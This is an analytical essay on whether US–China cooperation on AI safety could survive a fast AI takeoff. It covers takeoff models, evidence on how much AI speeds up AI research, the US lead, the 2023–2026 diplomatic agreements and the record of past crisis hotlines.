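# Could US–China Cooperation on AI Safety Survive a Fast Takeoff or the Arrival of AGI?

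## The question, its terms and the speed of AI progress

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each sees the other as its main rival. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack, and to hold a standing dialogue on advanced AI. Rivals have cooperated over dangerous technologies before, most often over nuclear weapons. It is an open question whether these two could keep cooperating through a very rapid rise in AI capability, or after one of them had AI that matches human experts.

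Suppose that AI systems in one country begin to speed up AI research, so that its pace doubles every three months, and that the other country follows the same path six months later. When the acceleration starts, the gap between them equals six months of progress at the old pace. It grows to 13 months after half a year and 52 after a full year, though the follower is still exactly six months behind by the calendar. Two governments that opened talks as near equals would, within a year, be more than four years apart, measured at the old pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a US–China pause in AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the capability gap, which is how far apart their capabilities are.

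### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as human experts. There is no agreed test for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a few writers believe it has already arrived. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, would look for "true creativity", including the ability to pose good scientific questions as well as answer them (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). An agreement whose terms changed "when AGI arrives" would therefore be open to dispute over whether it had arrived.

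Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a label for AI in general, so in official US texts the term can refer to much less capable systems.

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing AI research roughly as well as people to doing it far better. It could be sudden because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Gan expresses this feedback loop as a formula in which the pace of progress equals the research productivity of the current AI multiplied by the square root of the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) used for research. Gan applies the formula from an "Automated Coder", which automates machine-learning engineering, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Between those points, productivity rises tenfold and compute doubles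 every six months. The process takes 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half about three. By the end, research moves about 28 times as fast as at the start, an average of one doubling every three to four months.

These inputs are assumptions. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also runs a version that lasts 36 months. The total length matters less than the fact that a process with this kind of feedback makes most of its progress near the end.

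For diplomats, the time it takes to get from human-level AI research to superintelligence matters at least as much as when that transition begins. It could take years, months or weeks, and "fast takeoff" covers the last two. If it takes years, governments can renegotiate as they go, and Rendall and colleagues expect that states and societies could adapt. If it takes months, governments have time for an emergency summit and perhaps one amendment to an existing agreement, but hardly for a new treaty with inspectors. If it takes weeks, only arrangements already in operation can help.

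One takeoff can pass through several of these speeds. Gan's takeoff moves at the pace of years for most of its length and at the pace of months towards the end. If the same formula is extended past that endpoint, the next increase of equal size takes about a month. The formula may not hold that far, since slow experiments or a shortage of chips could hold back progress at any stage.

AGI could also arrive without a fast takeoff. The United States and China would then have years to adjust how they cooperate, but they would still have to keep cooperating while their economies and armed forces changed, perhaps a great deal and at different rates.

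### Three levels of cooperation, and what it means for each to survive

The least demanding form of cooperation is exchanging warnings of incidents and methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, because neither side has to give up any capability. This exchange survives if each government still sends warnings promptly and the other still believes them enough to act. It has failed if nobody uses the hotline in a crisis, even if both governments keep it staffed.

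Rules of conduct are more demanding. They restrict a government's use of AI, not its development. The standard example is a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Several nations have given such assurances, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. A rule of conduct survives if both sides still obey it when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, for instance when an opponent's systems react faster than a human commander can.

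Limits on development require the most of the two countries. The most detailed proposal is *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him. A limit survives if neither side can secretly exceed it for long enough to gain a decisive advantage. A planned end, such as the restart in 2040, does not count as a failure. Limits are also the most exposed to the commitment problem, in which a country that may soon be strong enough to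 break a deal cannot easily convince the other that it won't.

One level of cooperation could end while others continue. Two governments could abandon a limit on training but keep warning each other of accidents, and they might need those warnings more once the limit was gone.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, describes two ways experts read the present evidence. Some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool.

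The most detailed figures since then come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that OpenAI's AI agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, but in 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

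A doubled success rate does not mean that research goes twice as fast. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. People still supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, although some staff working on the initial stage of training had developed ideas with an agent. The work that agents cannot do also limits how much faster research can go. If half of a project becomes instantaneous and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes only twice as fast; a tenfold gain requires automating nine tenths of it. In September, OpenAI named hard-to-automate tasks and compute as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road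 to self-improving AI* (2026). The company was by then aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The better measure of takeoff is how quickly the models themselves improve, and that rate has changed little. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of a capability index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures a gain of 14 points a year from late 2024. The first rate is about a sixth faster, though the two figures cover different periods, and this increase is far smaller than a doubling every few months.

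Google DeepMind reached a similar result in October 2026, finding no significant speed-up in its own AI progress although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In an interview that month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "we are pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. He also described agents that already work in partial loops alongside human researchers, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, which drew on the interview.

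By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis in August, had told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, and that people would keep oversight of it. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) includes no measurement to support the claim about self-improvement. The two positions may be compatible, because AI can do a large part of the work on each new model while the overall rate of progress stays on trend, if each generation also takes more work than the last. An interview with the head of a company in a commercial race is weaker evidence than the company's own measurements from a few weeks before, but it is still a reason to watch the next set of measurements closely.

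Forecasts vary much more than the measurements do. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* cites an October 2026 Gladstone AI report in which most researchers interviewed, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months. Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In February 2026 Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested the end of the decade and Dario Amodei of Anthropic an earlier date. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

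The dates differ partly because the forecasts concern different events. "Emerging" self-improvement could mean only the partial loops that Pichai says already exist, whereas the 2023 survey asked about nearly every task that people do. Expected dates have also moved closer since that survey. Company researchers see more than outsiders do, but they have a stake in the answer.

There is less evidence about what would follow AGI. More than half of the participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. That argument is stronger for weapons and factories than for software, which a laboratory can change and run the same day.

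### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates of the American lead compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies release many of their strongest models with open weights, so the gap between closed and open models is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, scores each open-weight model on a fixed index and finds when a public closed model first matched that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). It had been 64 days behind when it was released. The Chinese developers had not slowed down, but a lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the next open model comes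 out. The date of measurement alone can therefore shift the result by a month or more.

The estimated lag also depends on the skill being measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, put the average lag on its general index at four months in May 2026. For cyber capability (skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software), the lag was six to seven months in October. It varies even among cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and by nearly seven on long simulated attacks against a whole network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

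Public tests probably make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. In July 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that this had happened with Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series.

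Comparisons of compute show a far larger American advantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one of China's largest AI data centres at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing compute. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But one site does not show a country's total compute, and Chinese developers also rent foreign cloud capacity and use imported and smuggled chips. Including all of these, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

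*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises the same institute's attempt to explain why the American lead in models is smaller than the lead in chips would suggest. The United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months, but the institute puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months. It attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's embassy has rejected accusations of improper distillation against Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. If the institute is right, the lead is this small partly because American companies offer their best models to the public. If a company kept its strongest systems for its own research during a takeoff, Chinese developers could no longer train on their outputs, and the lead could grow towards the 13 months that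 compute alone implies.

None of these comparisons includes unreleased models, so outsiders do not know how far apart the two countries' best such models are.

The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap when progress is faster. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now". Under Gan's formula, a rival exactly six months behind on the same path has covered only about 30% of the climb when the leader reaches the end of the takeoff. The follower Gan models does somewhat better because it gets some of the leader's ideas along the way. But the steepest part of the climb lasts about three months, and most current estimates of the lead are at least that long.

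## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, AI came up in at least six meetings between an American president and Xi Jinping, but none produced a treaty. The record consists of readouts and fact sheets, in which each government summarises a meeting in its own words, and of officials' later remarks. The commitments they record are political, so a government that ignores one may lose the other's trust but breaks no international law. The two sides can also describe the same conversation differently, and did so more than once in 2026.

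### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The idea of an AI hotline dates to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the meeting as the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a channel for emergencies, and officials received authority to begin talks the following year. Neither country took on any obligation about how it would build or use AI.

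The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an effort to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

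In Lima in November 2024, the two leaders got further on a narrower subject, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a much smaller promise than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that assesses it and the links that carry orders. A country could use AI in all of these while a person still decided whether to fire. The statement gave neither side a way to inspect the other's launch procedures, and Biden had two months left in office. Sullivan valued the agreement as a sign that the two governments "could actually do something on AI".

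### The lapse in 2025 and the Beijing summit

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but it showed little interest. He was speaking of a rival administration, but other evidence is consistent with his account. When Donald Trump met Xi in October 2025, it was Xi who listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases, as Fortune (2025) reported. By May 2026 American officials were exploring how to revive the talks.

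The reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from general release because of its ability to break into computer systems. Mythos alarmed both governments, according to the Los Angeles Times. Before Trump's trip to Beijing, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel to communicate about AI but had not settled how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, a Washington research centre, told the newspaper that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance.

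The United States and China came out of the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May intending to hold talks on AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and when asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). The Next Web, a technology news site, noted that neither government had said on the record what the guardrails would cover, and that the summit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI. The clearest official statement came four days after the summit, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answering a question at a daily briefing, said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (gov.cn, the Chinese government's website).

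### New York, Washington and the two September texts

Economic officials did the preparatory work. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. They announced plans for a formal dialogue and a proposed mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*. The officials had also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these exchanges within the trade consultations. The same negotiators therefore handle AI safety and tariffs, which gives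 the AI talks regular access to senior officials but also exposes them to trade disputes.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue; operationalise boards of trade, investment* reports that the two governments published separate statements afterwards. The American statement is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese statement lists eight outcomes, of which AI is the seventh, and appears in English in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

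| | White House | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
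| Incident channel | Both countries "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | Both countries "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |

The passages are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording together. Their wording on the incident channel differs only in the name of the technology. Both promise to set up a channel later, but neither sets a deadline, names an office to run it, defines an incident or requires a government to report one. A government could technically keep this promise by installing a line and never using it.

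The two governments disagree openly about the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because, he says, "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The fact sheet says that the two leaders agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept "artificial intelligence" in its own text. The difference matters little for now because both texts cover the same accidents. But if another US administration returned to the usual, narrower meaning of superintelligence, the American text would no longer cover most of the incidents that today's systems could cause, while the Chinese text still would.

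The two governments announced an AI agreement in nearly matching words. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but it appeared before the announcement. The institute last edited the piece on the afternoon of 25 September, more than five hours before the White House posted its fact sheet. The description still holds in a stricter sense, because neither government has published a signed or joint AI document.

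Separately from the eight outcomes, the Xinhua text records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The text does not connect this promise with AI, but a memorandum could still matter in an AI emergency. If an AI system broke into a military network, the victim's armed forces might notice first, and they would want to speak to their counterparts rather than to a treasury.

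Trump's and Xi's remarks were further apart than their texts. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. During the visit, Trump described China's position differently, telling reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to an Arabic-language report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

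The two governments had partly switched positions since Geneva. In 2024 American officials raised the danger of losing control of AI, and the Chinese side suspected an attempt to hold China back. By 2026 Xi was speaking of human control, and the American president suspected an attempt to do the same to the United States. Xi's concern may be sincere, since Mythos had worried Beijing too, but a country that is behind also gains if the country ahead slows down. Either motive leads to the same public statements, so neither government can tell the other's motive from statements alone.

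Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. The American broadcaster VOA reported his remarks in October, along with other experts' view that the two sides still had to decide which incidents would call for a warning.

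### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Neither September passage mentions testing. An exchange on testing would be the most useful addition since the summit, but Bessent said only that he expected it and did not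 say China had agreed.

In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries and said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report on the event, reports him as saying that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. The wording is a paraphrase by Chinese state media, but it fits the Chinese text of September better than the American one, which had treated the dialogue as already established.

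Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout mentions neither the incident channel nor the exchange due that month. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, without saying what it would contain. As of 20 November, the American side had published no readout, according to *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) in Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics.

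On the same day, in the same city, the two governments agreed on a written text. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration whose American and Chinese versions were identical except for the translation of Xi's title. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the declaration's four points concerns AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons and to add Russia, which was not a party to it.

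Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. At the summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", according to a later VOA report. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he then told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 20 November he told a press conference that the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

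One way to reconcile these statements is that Trump rejects rules from an international body but accepts a few safeguards agreed directly with Xi, so long as they put little burden on American industry. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, similarly sees Washington as wanting to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Xi's call for coordination in the readout is broader but no more specific, and it includes no rule that China would accept for itself.

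### The understanding on military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement issued after the talks contains the agreement. The closest passage in the Chinese readout is Xi's general call for human control of AI, which does not mention armed forces.

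Without a text, it is difficult to say what the two leaders agreed. Bessent described it in three ways in one interview: humans are always involved in any military decision that AI makes, AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The first version would apply even to a drone that picks its own target or an air-defence battery that fires within seconds. The third would permit both, as long as a commander had ordered the operation they were part of.

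The word "involved" is also vague. A commander who approves each of a machine's recommendations within a second or two is involved, but the machine has in effect made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He said that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an opponent. On 30 September, less than two months before Bessent's interview, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command could operate under a rule requiring human involvement, but it makes the definition of "involved" more important.

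Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for the decision to start a war, since neither government gains by leaving that choice to software. It is less plausible once fighting has begun, because the side that waits for a person to decide may lose. The understanding covers far more military activity than Lima did, but its only public basis is one official's account of a private conversation.

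### The position in early December 2026

In early December it was still unclear whether the exchange due in November had taken place, partly because it was unclear what counted as one. The Korea Times had taken the White House's phrase to mean the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the leaders fulfilled the promise by talking about AI for part of an hour. If the phrase meant a session of officials and technical experts, there is no sign of one in the reports from Shenzhen.

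There was also no public evidence that the incident channel was working. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Work on trade had moved faster. The two governments had chartered the Board of Trade in May and brought it into operation in September, and it held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the date, and an agricultural working group was to follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue has no comparable public record of dates, participants and working groups. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, since governments have reason to keep details of a security channel private. But the existence of a hotline is not usually secret, and announcing that it works would also reassure other countries.

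Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Both leaders confirmed the plan in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Reports of the plan don't mention AI being on the agenda, and the chip dispute and the trade truce, which expires in January, will compete for the leaders' time.

The agreement on a channel came 34 months after Woodside, nearly twice the length of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's example. Nobody was negotiating for much of that time, so the period after Mythos is a fairer guide to how fast this diplomacy can move. Both governments then had a reason to hurry, and their leaders met often, but they still took about five months to agree that a channel should exist, which is longer than the roughly three months that the steepest part of Gan's takeoff lasts.

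### Which level of cooperation each result belongs to

Nearly everything the two governments have put in writing belongs to the least demanding level of cooperation, the exchange of warnings and of methods for testing models. This level includes the dialogue and the incident channel, which Washington and Beijing have each announced. It will also include the military memorandum on crisis communication once the armed forces conclude it. The exchange of testing practices would belong here too, but the only evidence for it is Bessent's speech.

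Two of the results, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, are rules of conduct. The Lima statement is firmer because both presidents made it and its subject is clear. But Biden made it for the American side, and neither China's eight outcomes of September nor the three-way declaration of November repeats it. Trump and Xi would give up little by confirming it in writing, and doing so would remove doubt about whether the current American government considers itself committed to it.

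The two governments have no agreement at the third level, limits on development, and the American government has argued against such limits. Weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, in order to stay ahead of China. When CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could restrict military AI together with China and still win the race, he treated the two as separate matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead."

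## How crisis hotlines have performed

A crisis hotline is a direct line between two governments that stays ready for emergencies. It carries messages between leaders faster, and it removes doubt about who sent them because the two governments control both ends and share the codes. Above all, it lets a leader explain an accident or a military move before the rival acts on a wrong guess. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would have to do the same for AI. Since no AI line has been through a crisis, the evidence comes from older lines, most of which deal with nuclear weapons and armed forces.

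### The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 link

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained by letter. On 26 October a messenger brought Khrushchev's letter (1962), published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. It reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours later. The embassy had to translate the letter before sending it, but its telegram is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time. If the translation was ready by then, it took little more than two hours, and transmission and handling took the other nine.

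That was close to the worst case, since messages between the capitals could take up to 12 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. Soviet diplomats in Washington sent their cables home through a telegraph company's messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that the embassy could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

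The leaders' positions changed faster than their letters travelled. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that Kennedy and his advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Moscow's intentions. By 28 October Khrushchev was broadcasting his message by radio. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) answered "at once", before the official text reached him. The White House released his answer to the public. Broadcasting was fast, but it made every concession public, which neither leader would have wanted in a harder negotiation.

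Diplomats had discussed a direct line as early as 1958 without result. After the crisis, the United States proposed the link on 12 December 1962, the two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, less than nine months after the proposal. It carried text. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), the two countries rejected a telephone because leaders would have depended on rapid interpreting, whereas a written message gave them time to read carefully before they replied. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every day.

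### What the agreements of 1971 and 1987 added

The 1963 memorandum let the leaders decide when to send a message. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, made some messages mandatory. Each country had to notify the other immediately if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. In either case, the duty applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each country also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. The two governments were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline.

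In other unexplained nuclear incidents, a government "may" inform the other or ask for information, but it need not. The agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties, so each government judges for itself whether an event creates a risk of war. The list was still useful because an officer who saw an unknown object on radar did not have to work out whether the other government should be told, and a government later found to have kept quiet had broken a promise.

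In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices with their own link, separate from the leaders' hotline. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, and the American one is in the State Department. They mainly exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require, at first of missile launches and later also of inspections and other treaty business. The official account accompanying the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) expressly rules out a role for them in crisis management. Staff from the two centres meet at least once a year, and either government can withdraw with 12 months' notice.

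In 2013, long after the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres' link for major cyber incidents too, and on 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama sent a warning over it about interference in the American election, according to VOA. NBC Philadelphia reported that the message said international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applies in cyberspace. Officials did not have to build a new line or train new people for this. But the message was a threat, so it is little evidence of whether either government would have used the link to admit a cyber accident of its own.

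### How Washington and Moscow used the hotline

The best-documented case is the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, in which the United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. The hotline's first substantive message came from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at 7:59 a.m. Washington time on 5 June. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the war.

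On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet launched aircraft to protect it, and Moscow might have taken them for the start of an American intervention. According to declassified papers in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Johnson's message that the aircraft were only going to investigate left at 11:17 a.m. and arrived at 11:24, and Kosygin's answer arrived at 12:23 p.m., three minutes after he sent it. Kosygin had already passed the information to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote that such exchanges were "one reason the link was created".

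The same papers also suggest that the hotline helped by confirming the explanation, not by delivering it sooner. It assured Kosygin that the explanation came from Johnson personally and gave Johnson proof that Kosygin had received it. But an American diplomat had already telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington with the explanation at 10:15, an hour before Johnson's message left, and the fleet's commander had ordered his aircraft back at 10:40. The hotline was also sometimes slow. A message from Kosygin that morning took 27 minutes to cross and another 16 to reach the president.

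Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union might take military action that could lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this moment. One could also argue that a plain threat is safer than a vague one, because the other side then knows where the danger lies. The fighting stopped that day, but Israel had already taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway, so it is unclear whether the threat or the hotline helped end it.

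Later leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he had sent a hotline message during the 1971 India–Pakistan war "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he had used it for his toughest message, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But neither side used the line in the weeks of rising tension before the 1967 war.

### What happened when the United States called China

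The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998, one between their defence ministries since 2008 and one for incidents in space since 2015, according to a 2023 commentary by Kevin Chen for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore. President Bill Clinton used the presidential line in 1998 to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, an issue on which the two countries had no dispute with each other. But during crises between the two countries, China has mostly not answered American calls.

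On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. According to RSIS, American officials tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts after the collision, as they had after the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two governments negotiated the crew's release through ordinary diplomacy.

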